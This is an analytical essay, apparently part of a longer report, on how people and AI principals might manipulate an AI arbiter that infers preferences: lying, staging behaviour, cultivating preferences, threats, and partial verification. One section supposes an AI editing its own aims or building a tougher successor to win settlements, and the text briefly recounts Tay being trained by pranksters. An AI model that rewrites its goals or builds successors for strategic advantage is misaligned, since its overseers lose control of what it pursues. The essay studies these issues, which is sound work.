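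If Ben expects this, his best demonstration would be 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, which is impossible, so he does no pruning at all. The AI then settles on 0.5. Ana still does best to prune all day, so neither can gain by changing their behaviour. Ben comes out ahead because his ideal left him more room to exaggerate. The AI has learned that Ana wants more pruning than Ben, but not how much either wants.

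Fickinger and colleagues tested the recipe on simulated demonstrators moving around a grid. Their program very quickly found the misleading demonstration, which differed from what the demonstrator would have done alone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, shows that whether honesty is best depends on the partner's preferences. A demonstrator who cared about two of the grid's three features did best by being honest when the partner cared only about one of those two, but not when the partner cared only about the third.

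Neither test involved people. The recipe also requires knowing the partner's demonstration in advance, although a rough idea is sometimes enough. In the orchard, for example, Ana only needs to know that Ben will show 0.6 or less to conclude that she should prune all day.

### Using conduct that has real consequences

As a remedy, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from conduct that matters to people for its own sake, a method they call collegial. Their example of the opposite is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters who had little to lose from what they typed had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

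In their model, a demonstrator maximises

β × (reward from the demonstration itself) + (reward from what the AI does afterwards)

where β measures how much the demonstration matters compared with the AI's later actions. Let M be the most that the AI's later actions could be worth to anyone, and let γ be the least that anyone loses by doing something other than what is best for them now. Honesty is a dominant strategy if

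β > M/γ

because any other demonstration then costs at least βγ, which is more than the settlement could repay. This is true whatever the others show and whatever rule the AI uses. If Ana would lose at least 1 by doing anything but her usual work, and the settlement could be worth at most 10 to her, she will be honest whenever β is above 10.

A smaller β can still discourage lying. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose a voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two votes go to her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, there is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins, and she gets 0.4. But if she votes by taking an option for herself, and its value to her counts as much as the result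 (β = 1), she gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by being honest and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by lying.

They calculate that a voter could gain by lying for a third of all possible utility functions when β is 0, but for only a ninth when β is 1. The same geometry gives a share of 1/(3(1 + 2β)) for any β. The share is still 28 per cent if the vote matters only a tenth as much as the result, and it falls below 2 per cent if the vote matters ten times as much.

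Even when people act honestly, the AI may not learn enough to find a good compromise, since people naturally show what they like best and not what they would settle for. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the AI let people take turns choosing actions, and reward each person for an action only the first time they choose it. People then work down their lists, and an action scores more points the earlier people choose it. After each round, the AI has a small chance of stopping and picking an action at random, which gives people a reason to start with their favourite. If the AI gets through all the rounds without stopping, it draws an action with probability proportional to that action's points.

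This method has a worst-case guarantee, but it can perform poorly. The chances of stopping early add up to one half. If the AI used it to choose among the four plans for the valley, it would pick the compromise, C, about a quarter of the time, no better than choosing at random.

### When the settlement is worth more than the conduct

An arbiter would often decide things that matter much more than the conduct it observes. If the AI watches Ana for a day and then runs the orchard for twenty years, it is worth it for her to waste that day to get two decades of pruning the way she likes. In the earlier version of the paper, too, the weight on a person's own conduct falls as the AI acts more often. The remedy therefore works best when little depends on the settlement.

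The condition for honesty also requires every departure from naive conduct to cause a loss of at least γ. No such minimum exists when people can vary their conduct smoothly. Suppose Ana's loss from the settlement is the square of its distance from her ideal, and her loss from a day's work is β times the square of the work's distance from that ideal. Ben honestly shows 0.4.

| β | What Ana shows | Time the AI spends pruning |
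|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.605 |

Ana loses almost nothing by exaggerating slightly, because a day close to her ideal is nearly as good as the ideal, but the exaggeration still moves the settlement in her favour. Making her lose more by exaggerating reduces the exaggeration but never eliminates it.

The arbiter could also watch for longer. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues prove a limit on how many choices a person would want to stage before a single decision. The limit is the most the decision could be worth to them, divided by the least they lose on each staged choice. If the decision is worth at most 50 to Ana and she loses at least 1 on each staged choice, she would never stage more than 50. That is half of a record of 100 choices, but only 1 per cent of a record of 5,000. A longer record therefore reduces the influence of staged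 choices if the arbiter gives every choice a similar weight, but it takes longer to collect.

Records from before anyone expected an arbiter are even safer, because nobody had a reason to stage their behaviour for one. But these records go out of date, and once people know that arbiters use old records, they have a reason to be careful about everything they do.

Staging behaviour is also easier for some parties than for others. A large landowner can plant a few fields badly without much trouble, while a family that lives on its harvest cannot. If the arbiter takes both parties' behaviour at face value, the landowner has more opportunity to mislead it. Giving the observed behaviour greater consequences would deter both from staging, but it would not remove this advantage.

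### What people do when an algorithm learns from them

Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people behave strategically. They recruited 750 people for two five-minute sessions and analysed the results of 657. The player chose songs at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from the algorithm. Half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the others believed they were helping to find out what people in general like. Before the second session, some read that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest read neither statement.

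People in the first of these groups used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those in the second, according to the headline figure, though the averages of 11.7 and 6.4 give a ratio of about 1.8. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who did not, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm.

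People who read about listening time also used the buttons less than those who read nothing, although their instructions did not mention buttons. This makes it less likely that participants were just doing what the researchers seemed to want. But the information had about the same effect whether or not people expected recommendations, so some of the change may have been habit rather than calculation.

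In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described behaving strategically on their own platforms. The figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers, and its results varied a lot between runs. The answers include both kinds of staging. One person wanted more punk, so they gave a thumbs-up to a punk song they hated. Another clicked "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they enjoyed, to stop YouTube from working out their taste.

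Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Some were told that their answers would train an AI to make offers. They changed their behaviour to teach it to be fair, whether or not they could benefit themselves. They continued to do so in a later session, even after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything. Staged behaviour can therefore become a habit, and perhaps eventually a real preference.

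In the first experiment of an earlier study, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people each responded to 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. Those who thought they were training an AI they would meet later rejected more of the offers of 3 dollars or less. In the second experiment, with more than 330 people, those training an AI only for others rejected unfair offers as often as those training it for themselves. The bonus was 5 per cent of the winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer cost at most 15 cents. People might reject fewer unfair offers if doing so cost them more.

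It is also unclear how much people were calculating. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) told some participants that they would train an AI to respond to offers that they or others would make later. To earn the most, participants should have accepted unfair offers, both to keep the money and to teach the AI to accept such offers. Instead they rejected them, which suggests they were following their intuitions about fairness.

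People also have to know what the observer is doing. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their answers train an AI but chose not to read how. Those who skipped the explanation behaved much like people who had never heard about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. If an arbiter published how it learns, the few principals who read the explanation might be the only ones to change their behaviour to influence what the arbiter infers.

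The largest body of evidence comes from assessments. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI would assess them, because they believed an AI values analytical qualities. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they would approach a task. The average was 6.00 out of 7 for those facing an AI and 5.59 for those facing a human. In a field test on the freelancing site Upwork, with 278 applications, the averages were 4.41 for an AI and 4.02 for a human, although Goergen and colleagues could not guarantee that applicants were assigned at random.

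In one of the studies, participants facing an AI described themselves as more analytical than people who were not being assessed did, so greater honesty with a machine does not fully explain the effect. But most of the measures were self-descriptions, which are closer to reports than to conduct that takes effort or sacrifice. People can also guess wrongly about what the AI values, and Goergen and colleagues warn that the changes they make may then be misinformed.

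None of these experiments had people compete over a shared settlement. Music listeners want an algorithm that predicts their taste well, so most of the behaviour they stage should help it do so. Ultimatum game players were trying to make an AI fair, often for other people. Job applicants are more like an arbiter's principals, because they may want the job whether or not they suit it, but they are not trying to shift a compromise away from someone else's ideal.

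The experiments show that people readily change their conduct for an algorithm, even when the stakes are low and they have read only a sentence or two about it. They do not show how often people would mislead an arbiter or how much they would give up to do so. In Possajennikov and Saran's bargaining experiments, most people misreported their values to gain at a partner's expense, which suggests that many would try. The prospect of losing something could deter them in some cases, but this evidence does not show how much they would have to lose.

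### Telling help from deceit

An arbiter cannot tell from staged conduct alone whether it is helpful or misleading, because that depends on how the arbiter interprets it. Suppose β is 1, and the arbiter has learned that people in Ana's position exaggerate as much as the table shows. When it sees her spend 0.88 of the day pruning, it correctly infers that her ideal is 0.8. If she honestly shows 0.8, it infers an ideal of only 0.73, so she has to exaggerate for the arbiter to understand her. The same 0.88 would mislead an arbiter that took her conduct at face value.

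## Changing what one wants to win a better settlement

Ana's lies and her misleading crops work only while the arbiter is wrong about what she wants. She could also become as bold as she pretends to be. Nobody becomes bold just by deciding to, but Ana could take small gambles until they stopped worrying her, or spend time with people who enjoy risk. If she does this to get more of the river, her new boldness is a cultivated preference.

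It is hard to call this lying, because Ana truthfully reports linear utility when the arbiter asks her about gambles. Her diary, her farm accounts and a perfect scan of her brain would all show the same thing. A Nash arbiter then gives her half the river instead of a third, which is the correct settlement for her new preferences.

Ana is better off whether she judges the result by her old utility function or her new one. She gains as much under the old one as she would have by lying, and her utility under the new one rises from 0.333 to 0.5. Ben loses as much as he would have from the lie.

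Unlike a lie, a real preference affects everything else she does. Once Ana truly has linear utility, she will plant the risky crop in every field, because it yields slightly more on average than the safe one. Judged by her old utilities, each field of the risky crop is a loss, and the extra water makes up for six such fields but not seven.

She can avoid even this drawback by changing her preferences slightly less. With an exponent of 0.97 instead of 1, she still narrowly prefers the safe crop, so she farms exactly as before. An arbiter that reads her preferences correctly gives her 49 per cent of the river, which is nearly all the benefit of the larger change.

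### Why a distorted preference can pay

Economists have studied this effect mostly in games without an arbiter. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, consider players who have an actual payoff, such as money, but act as if something else mattered too. They call this extra element a disposition, and it might be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of disposition, some amount of it earns a player more of the actual payoff than having none. The amount may have to be negative, because a little spite usually hurts a player in games where a little altruism helps.

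A disposition affects a player's payoff directly, by changing what the player does, and indirectly, by changing what others do in response. A player whose action already gives the highest payoff loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, because a smooth payoff curve is nearly flat at its peak. The effect of the others' response is usually larger than this loss.

Suppose Ana and Ben both grow onions for the same market. If Ana brings x tonnes and Ben brings y, the price is 1 − x − y thousand dollars per tonne. When both care only about money, each brings a third of a tonne and earns 111 dollars. Now suppose Ana comes to love growing onions, so that each tonne feels worth an extra 250 dollars to her. She brings half a tonne, and Ben, who can see that she will, cuts back to a quarter of a tonne.

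| | Ana earns | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither loves growing onions | $111 | $111 |
| Ana does, and Ben knows | $125 | $63 |
| Ana does, but Ben doesn't know | $95 | $69 |
| Both do, and both know | $69 | $69 |

Ana profits from her enthusiasm only if Ben knows about it. If he knows, each of them earns more by loving onions, whether or not the other does. But if they both love onions, they both earn less than if neither did.

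Such a change can happen without anyone planning it. Heifetz and colleagues show that if people with higher payoffs have more children or more imitators, the population will generally not end up caring only about the actual payoff. Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler (2005), in *Learning to like what you have*, use a similar argument to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand much more for something they own than they would have paid for it. They argue that evolution favours this attachment because it improves people's position when they bargain over a trade.

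The pump is worth 0.4 to Ben and 0.6 to Ana. An arbiter that splits the difference sets a price of 0.5. If Ben grows fond enough of the pump to value it at 0.5, the price rises to 0.55. But if he comes to value it above 0.6, there is no sale, and by his old valuation he loses the 0.1 he would have gained by selling at 0.5.

Heifetz and colleagues assume that players can vary their actions smoothly and reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that such models usually limit the available strategies artificially, by assuming that people always play an equilibrium for the preferences they have. This is less of a worry with an arbiter, because the settlement rule determines the response to Ana's new preference and Ben doesn't have to work it out himself.

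### Why better inference makes change pay more

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya model players who can observe each other's preferences always, never or some of the time. When players can never observe them, any stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game played for the actual payoffs, so distorting one's preferences brings no lasting advantage.

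If players can always observe each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. In a wasteful outcome, newcomers who recognise their own kind can do better than everyone else by cooperating with one another and treating others as before. Two onion growers who recognised each other's restraint, for example, could each bring a quarter of a tonne and earn 125 dollars. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the analysis to players from separate populations. The efficiency result helps little in the river case because every division that uses all the water is already efficient, so when Ana changes her preferences she can gain only what Ben loses.

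A rare but complete look at an opponent's preferences can matter more than a constant vague impression. Dekel and his colleagues found that even a tiny chance of seeing those preferences completely can upset a wasteful equilibrium that would otherwise be stable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, shows that if what people see is almost uninformative, every strict equilibrium (one where anyone who switched would do worse) stays stable, however often they see it.

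An arbiter that infers preferences well gives people that complete view and acts on it. Suppose Ana always claims an exponent of 1, and the arbiter's estimate is a weighted average of her claim and her true exponent.

| Weight on the truth | Ana's share if she only lies | Her share if she really changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half | 0.43 | 0.5 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.5 |

When the arbiter accepts whatever Ana says, she has no reason to bother changing her preferences. As it gets better at inferring what she wants, lying gains her less, and actually changing her preferences gains her more than lying would. Better inference therefore reduces lying but rewards another kind of manipulation. How many people would switch depends on how hard it is to change their preferences.

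### Expensive tastes

Political philosophers have asked whether people deserve more because they have made themselves harder to satisfy. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin imagined a society that distributes resources so that everyone has equal welfare. One of its members, Louis, deliberately cultivates an expensive taste. He now needs more money than others to be equally satisfied, and the society would have to give it to him.

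Dworkin thought this was unfair. Louis could keep his old tastes, or adopt new ones and accept being less satisfied with the same fair share of resources. He was not entitled to extra resources from other people to make up the difference. Dworkin concluded that justice should equalise resources instead of welfare.

Ana's boldness resembles an expensive taste. A third of the river used to give her 58 per cent of the satisfaction she would get from all of it. Now that her utility is linear, she needs 58 per cent of the water to reach that level. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each principal the same fraction of the most they could gain, is close to equal welfare in this case. It gave Ana and Ben each 62 per cent of that maximum before she changed, and gives them each 50 per cent now. On this measure, she has made herself worse off along with Ben, as Louis would if he shared the cost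 of his new taste with everyone else.

But Ana's case looks worse than Louis's, because she changed what she wanted in order to get more water in the settlement, which she did, rather than for the satisfaction. Louis wanted a more refined life, and the extra money only keeps his welfare from falling as a result.

Dworkin's solution would give Ana and Ben equal shares of everything and let them trade. If they have only one river to divide, there is nothing to trade, so each gets half regardless of what they want. With several goods and only two traders, Ana could still shift the exchange rate by changing her preferences, but in a large market she could hardly affect it.

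In 1989 G. A. Cohen replied that the line should depend on whether people are responsible for their disadvantage, and that Dworkin had drawn it in the wrong place. In one of Cohen's examples, Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped it, so Cohen thinks he has a claim to compensation, while Louis has no claim because he chose his taste.

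Cohen's principle fits the common intuition about Ana better. If she had been bold all her life, few people would accuse her of taking advantage of Ben by saying so. But an arbiter following this principle would also need to know where preferences came from, because it would have to give different shares to a woman who was always bold and a woman who trained herself to be, even if their preferences were now identical.

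### Converts, children and successors

A man might join a religion that holds a certain hill sacred, and an arbiter might then award him the hill because he cares about it so much. His faith is a cultivated preference if he converted to get the hill and then came to believe, but not if he would have converted without an arbiter, even though he benefited from it. The religion may also attract more converts because its members do well in settlements, although none of them planned to gain by it.

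When parents raise a child to support a cause, one person plans the change and another ends up with the preference. Suppose Ana brings up her daughter to believe that the family must never give up water. The daughter is sincere and did not choose her upbringing, so on Cohen's view she is not responsible for what she wants. If the arbiter gives her preference full weight, Ana's plan succeeds. If it discounts the preference, the daughter is worse off because of what her mother did. It seems impossible to be fully fair to the daughter without rewarding Ana's plan.

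People can also keep a preference from changing because it helps them get a better settlement. Ben may stay away from Ana's dry farm because he suspects that a week there would make him more generous. A political party could discourage its members from reading the other side's case before a settlement. Neither has adopted a new preference, but if they would have been willing to learn more had there been no arbiter, they are shaping their preferences to influence it, just as Ana did.

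An AI system could change its preferences to win a better settlement far more easily than a person could. It might only need to edit its own aims or build a successor with tougher ones, rather than practice for years. Heifetz and colleagues point out that their result also applies to delegates, so players can generally gain by hiring someone with different preferences to play for them. An AI's successor would be such a delegate, though it might permanently replace the AI that built it.

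Suppose an AI principal builds a successor that truly considers any share of the river below 99 per cent worse than no settlement. Ana was lying when she made this claim, but the successor would be telling the truth and would refuse a smaller share. If Ben's side builds a similar successor, no settlement is possible. An arbiter could refuse to consider such extreme preferences, but it would be rejecting an honest report. Building a successor is also risky for the original AI, which benefits only if the successor uses the water as the original would have wanted. A slightly tougher successor is therefore safer than a completely different one.

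### Settling by earlier preferences

One remedy is for the arbiter to base the settlement on what the principals wanted at some earlier date. If they learn the date only after it has passed, they cannot affect the settlement by changing their preferences.

But people also change for good reasons. In one version of the river and pasture example, Ana values all the water at 3 and all the pasture at 1, while Ben has the opposite preferences. If each has honestly come to hold the other's old preferences since the chosen date, the arbiter still gives Ana the water and Ben the pasture, and each gets something now worth 1 instead of 3. They could fix this by swapping, but not if the settlement were about something they have to share, such as a noise rule.

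If the arbiter regularly used ten-year-old preferences, people would also have time to prepare by changing theirs in advance. Ana would have to live with her new boldness for ten years before it improved her settlement, which would put off most people but perhaps not a church, a government or an AI system that plans far ahead. Children and successors created during those ten years would have no earlier preferences for the arbiter to use.

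### Tracing preferences to their source

An arbiter could look at how each preference arose instead of choosing a date. AI safety researchers have discussed bargaining with a modified or successor agent as though it had the original agent's aims. An AI principal would then gain nothing by building a tougher successor, because the settlement would stay the same and the successor would like it less.

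This is easiest to imagine for AI systems, whose developers may keep training records and logs of earlier versions' thinking. Very capable AIs might be able to reconstruct one another's histories even without such records. For people, the arbiter would need something like the power Yudkowsky (2004) imagines for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others. The AI examines the history of Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards.

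Even with a complete history of how Ana's preferences changed, the arbiter would still have to decide which changes count. If she became bolder because she survived an illness, her new preference should presumably count, but not if she became bolder to get more water. She could also have mixed motives, such as choosing adventurous friends partly because she liked them and partly because she expected them to change her. A full record of her thoughts would show both motives but wouldn't settle whether the change should count.

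It is also unclear how far back an arbiter should trace the origins of a preference. If Huck and colleagues are right, people's attachment to what they own exists because it helped their ancestors bargain. An arbiter that discounted every preference with such an origin might have to tell people that they don't really mind losing their homes. If it discounted only deliberate changes in preferences, it would miss the ones that spread by imitation or upbringing.

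The other difficulty is that the modified agent has to live with the settlement. Suppose a settlement based on its creator's aims would give the successor a third of the river, but the successor prefers no settlement to a third. It will refuse if it is free to, and then Ben gets nothing either. If it isn't, the arbiter is serving a principal that may no longer exist.

### Preferences people would have on reflection

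A more ambitious remedy is to ignore what people want now and base the settlement on what they would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is for a superintelligence to work out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, the AI should recognise that he would want box B.

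Extrapolation would help with the party that discourages reading, because it supplies the knowledge that the party's members avoided. It might also remove some cultivated preferences, because Yudkowsky wants it to include only the desires that people would want included. If Fred would be horrified by his hatred once it had faded, the AI leaves out his wish to kill Steve.

Ana may feel no such horror. She wanted her future boldness to count because it would bring her more water, and she still wants that for the same reason after she changes. Knowing more would only confirm that being bolder gets her more water. The preference no longer counts if she also wishes to be someone who would not take water from Ben in this way. Yudkowsky thinks most people wish to be better than they are, but he calls his own reasoning on this point worthless.

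His proposal could even reward some kinds of cultivation. He provisionally suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that a wish should count for more if stronger emotions or a more settled philosophy support it. Under these rules, a movement would gain by making its members passionate and certain, as long as their certainty survived the extrapolation.

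Yudkowsky briefly considers people manipulating their extrapolated votes. He writes that he would like his own choices to play a part, but not in a way he understood well enough to be tempted to manipulate the result. People who can't predict how changing their wishes would affect the result don't know which wishes to cultivate. But principals would then have to trust a settlement they could not check, and a principal with a very capable AI might work out how wishes affect the result anyway.

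The proposal also has the political purpose of giving people no motive to fight over how the AI starts out. Dennis, for example, thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky doubts that any third party, if barred from naming themselves, would advise the AI's builders to listen to Dennis. He also imagines religious extremists who are building a superintelligence and ask themselves what they would advise an unbeliever building one to do. They couldn't expect him to follow their scripture, but they could advise him to consult everyone's extrapolated wishes, and then they should follow the same advice. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether careful projects with different values would have nothing left to fight over.

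Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on the experimental method. Such agreement is easier while nobody knows the answer. A comment on the page objects that counting everyone equally would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, giving them something to fight for. The commenter suggests that a plan for avoiding conflict would more naturally give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect.

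Even if everyone accepted the starting point, they could still have a reason to change themselves before the extrapolation began. To address a related problem, Arbital's account proposes an extrapolated vote by the project's contributors on whether to accept the result. The AI would delete any concern about this vote from the extrapolated minds, so that they don't adjust their wishes to get the result approved. This would stop the extrapolated minds from acting strategically, but it wouldn't remove the effects of real people's earlier strategies. To remove those, the AI would again have to trace preferences to their source.

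Arbital's account also counts only people alive now. If a project fixed the list of these people in advance, nobody could gain votes by having more children or building more AI systems, but people could still influence what those on the list want.

### Real wells and real threats

Ana could also leave her preferences alone and improve her fallback by digging a well instead of lying about one. Suppose she and Ben both have linear utility, and a well would be worth as much to its owner as a fifth of the river if there were no settlement. If only Ana has a well, a Nash arbiter gives her 0.6 of the river instead of half.

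This is true only if a settlement would make the well useless, perhaps because its terms require her to close it. If utilities are linear and she could use the well either way, it would add the same amount to her fallback and to what she has after a settlement. Her gain from settling would then depend only on her share of the river, and the arbiter would still divide it equally. The well improves her share only to the extent that she won't use it after they settle.

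If digging a well costs 4 per cent of what the river is worth, Ana ends up with 0.56 when she alone digs. If Ben digs too, they split the river equally and each has 0.46 after paying for a well that nobody uses. Each does better by digging, whatever the other does, so both may waste the money.

If Ana digs a well just to influence the arbiter, she is acting strategically, as she would be if she cultivated a preference for the same purpose. But she deceives nobody, and people usually accept such tactics in ordinary bargaining. An employee who gets another job offer before asking for a raise has done nothing dishonest, even if she never meant to leave. The best objection to digging such a well is that it is wasteful.

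Threats are harder to accept, because they work by making someone else's fallback worse. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to bargainers who first choose what they will do if there is no agreement. These threats determine the fallbacks, and the settlement follows from them. If Ana threatens to foul the river, at a cost of 0.1 to herself and 0.3 to Ben, the fallbacks become −0.1 and −0.3, and her share is

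(1 − 0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6

She gets as much as she did with the well, without spending anything or carrying out the threat. The threat works because Ben would lose more than she would if she carried it out.

Nash's bargainers must be bound to carry out their threats, because otherwise Ben could ignore a threat that would also hurt Ana. A deliberately acquired preference can replace that commitment. If Ana comes to hate Ben enough to enjoy ruining his water, fouling the river no longer leaves her worse off overall, and an accurate arbiter will predict that she would do it.

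A 2023 note in Arbital's account gives an extreme example, which it credits to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose the fallback is to let a randomly chosen person decide humanity's future, and 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose also that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best future would be good, and that the other 99 per cent agree on what the best future is. The fallback is then worth

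0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

to them, so they would rather accept a settlement that gives them nothing. As a settlement rule, the random dictator gives nobody a reason to lie. As a fallback, it gives people a reason to become cruel.

An arbiter could refuse to reward threats by setting each principal's fallback at what they would have if the others left them alone. It would count Ana's well but not her plan to foul the river. The case is less clear if she lives upstream and takes more water than she needs, since taking water is part of farming but also a way to hurt Ben. If the principals can still walk away, Ana may reject a settlement that ignores the harm she could actually do to him.

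## Catching some lies: how accurate the arbiter must be

To trace preferences to their source, an arbiter would have to read people almost perfectly. Ordinary lies are easier to deter, because an arbiter that catches only some of them can still leave liars worse off, on average, than if they had told the truth.

In the original river example, honesty is worth 0.577 to Ana and the claim of linear utility is worth 0.707. Suppose the arbiter catches that lie with probability p and gives a caught liar no water. Lying is then worth (1 − p) × 0.707 to her on average, so she does better by being honest if

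(1 − p) × 0.707 < 0.577, or p > 0.184

The arbiter therefore has to catch only a little over 18 per cent of such lies. It has to catch more when lying brings a larger gain, as happens with many principals or under the scaled utilitarian sum.

| Case | Honesty is worth | The lie is worth | Lies the arbiter must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution, Ana and Ben | 0.577 | 0.707 | 18% |
| Nash solution, a hundred people | 0.071 | 0.1 | 29% |
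| Scaled sum, Ana and Ben | 0.5 | 0.995 | 50% |

The punishment matters as much as the accuracy. If a caught liar still got a quarter of the river, worth 0.5 to Ana, the arbiter would have to catch 63 per cent of her lies to deter her. If it only corrected her report and gave her the third of the river she would have got by reporting honestly, she would lose nothing by lying, however often it caught her.

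Ana can also tell a smaller lie. If she claims an exponent of 0.6 instead of her true 0.5, she gets 37.5 per cent of the river, worth 0.612 to her, and the arbiter has to catch only 6 per cent of such lies to deter her. But small lies are harder to notice. Suppose the chance of catching a lie is proportional to the size of the exaggeration. An arbiter that catches the full lie 20 per cent of the time will then catch the small one only 4 per cent of the time, which is less than the 6 per cent needed, so Ana tells the small lie instead of the full one.

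### False alarms

A fallible arbiter will also flag some honest people. If it flags 5 per cent of honest reports and gives those people nothing, honesty is worth only 0.95 × 0.577 = 0.548 to Ana. The arbiter then has to catch 22 per cent of lies. With a false alarm rate of f, the condition is

p > 1 − (1 − f) × 0.577/0.707

Honest people bear this loss even when the threat works. If it works perfectly, nobody lies and everyone the arbiter punishes is innocent. That makes the threat even harder to carry out than the arbiter's promise to refuse some good deals over the pump. If the forfeited water goes to Ben, he also has a reason to make Ana look dishonest.

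The arbiter can reduce the harm by checking only the claims that people have a reason to fake. Under the Nash solution, nobody gains by pretending to be cautious, so the arbiter can accept Ana's honest report without checking it, and the threshold for her falls back to 18 per cent. All the false alarms then fall on people like Ben, who really do have linear utility.

### Claims that are partly checkable

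In 1986 the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont modeled people whose true preferences limit which false reports they can get away with. In *Mechanism Design*, Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues give the example of a machine that can pretend to be slower than it is, but not faster. The impossibility theorems assume that anyone can report any preferences, so they don't automatically apply here.

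Whether an arbiter escapes these limits depends on which lies remain possible. If people could hide boldness but not fake it, the Nash solution would be safe in the river example, because only faking boldness helps the liar. Catching every large exaggeration but missing the small ones would not be enough. Under a strategyproof rule that uses no chance and wastes no water, Ana must get the same share for any two reports she could swap without the arbiter noticing. A chain of small swaps connects all her possible reports, so her share still can't depend on what she says. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a similar result for voting, that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem holds even if a voter can lie only by swapping two neighbouring options in their ranking.

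Partial checking can also make it useful to let people lie. Suppose an arbiter wants to give extra water to farmers whose land is dry or very dry, but not to those whose land is damp. Each farmer can exaggerate by one step without the arbiter noticing. If the arbiter gives extra water to everyone who claims to have dry land, the farmers with damp land will claim it too. If it gives extra water only to those who claim very dry land, the farmers with dry land will exaggerate and get it, but those with damp land can't, because they would have to exaggerate by two steps. This rule gives everyone what the arbiter intended, which no rule that relied on honest reports could do without payments.

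The revelation principle therefore fails in this example. Green and Laffont identified the condition under which it holds, which they called the nested range condition. *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network* (2019) describes this condition as a kind of transitivity. If damp land can pass as dry and dry land as very dry, then damp land must also be able to pass as very dry. According to *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020), the condition is necessary and sufficient. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails, finding the best rule is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in all large cases. This is true even when there are only two outcomes and everyone wants the same one.

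### Fines and tests

Caragiannis and colleagues also consider an arbiter that catches lies only with some probability. They show that any settlement rule can be made safe for honest people if every lie carries some risk of detection and payments can be as large as necessary. Those payments can be very large. If the arbiter catches 1 per cent of lies and never flags honest people, it must fine Ana about 12 times what the whole river is worth to her when it catches her lying.

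False alarms limit this approach. Suppose the arbiter flags 6 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of honest reports. A fine of just under 12 rivers would again stop Ana from lying. But even if she reported honestly, she would expect to pay about 0.58 in fines, which is more than the 0.55 that the water is worth to her on average, so she would refuse to take part.

A strong disincentive to lie may not always be necessary. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models one sender and one receiver who communicate in a language too poor to describe everything the sender knows. Even a tiny disincentive to lie can be enough for the receiver to learn everything, which is impossible without one. Fickinger and colleagues describe their remedy, learning from behavior that has real consequences, as a soft version of partial verification.

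How easily one person can pass as another also depends on the test. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) lets the arbiter choose a pass-or-fail test after hearing a claim, and assumes that anyone can fail on purpose. An arbiter could then use a test of nerve to support a claim of boldness, but not a claim of caution, because a bold person could deliberately fail it. The test is still useful here because people have a reason to fake boldness, not caution.

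Ball and Kattwinkel apply their model to a seller who can partly check which group a buyer belongs to. As the tests improve from useless to perfect, the seller's maximum profit rises smoothly from the most it could earn without tests to the whole value of the sale. Ana's case has a sharp threshold of 18 per cent because the settlement rule and the punishment are fixed. An arbiter that could adjust them would also benefit from moderately accurate tests.

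### Paying for a perfect check

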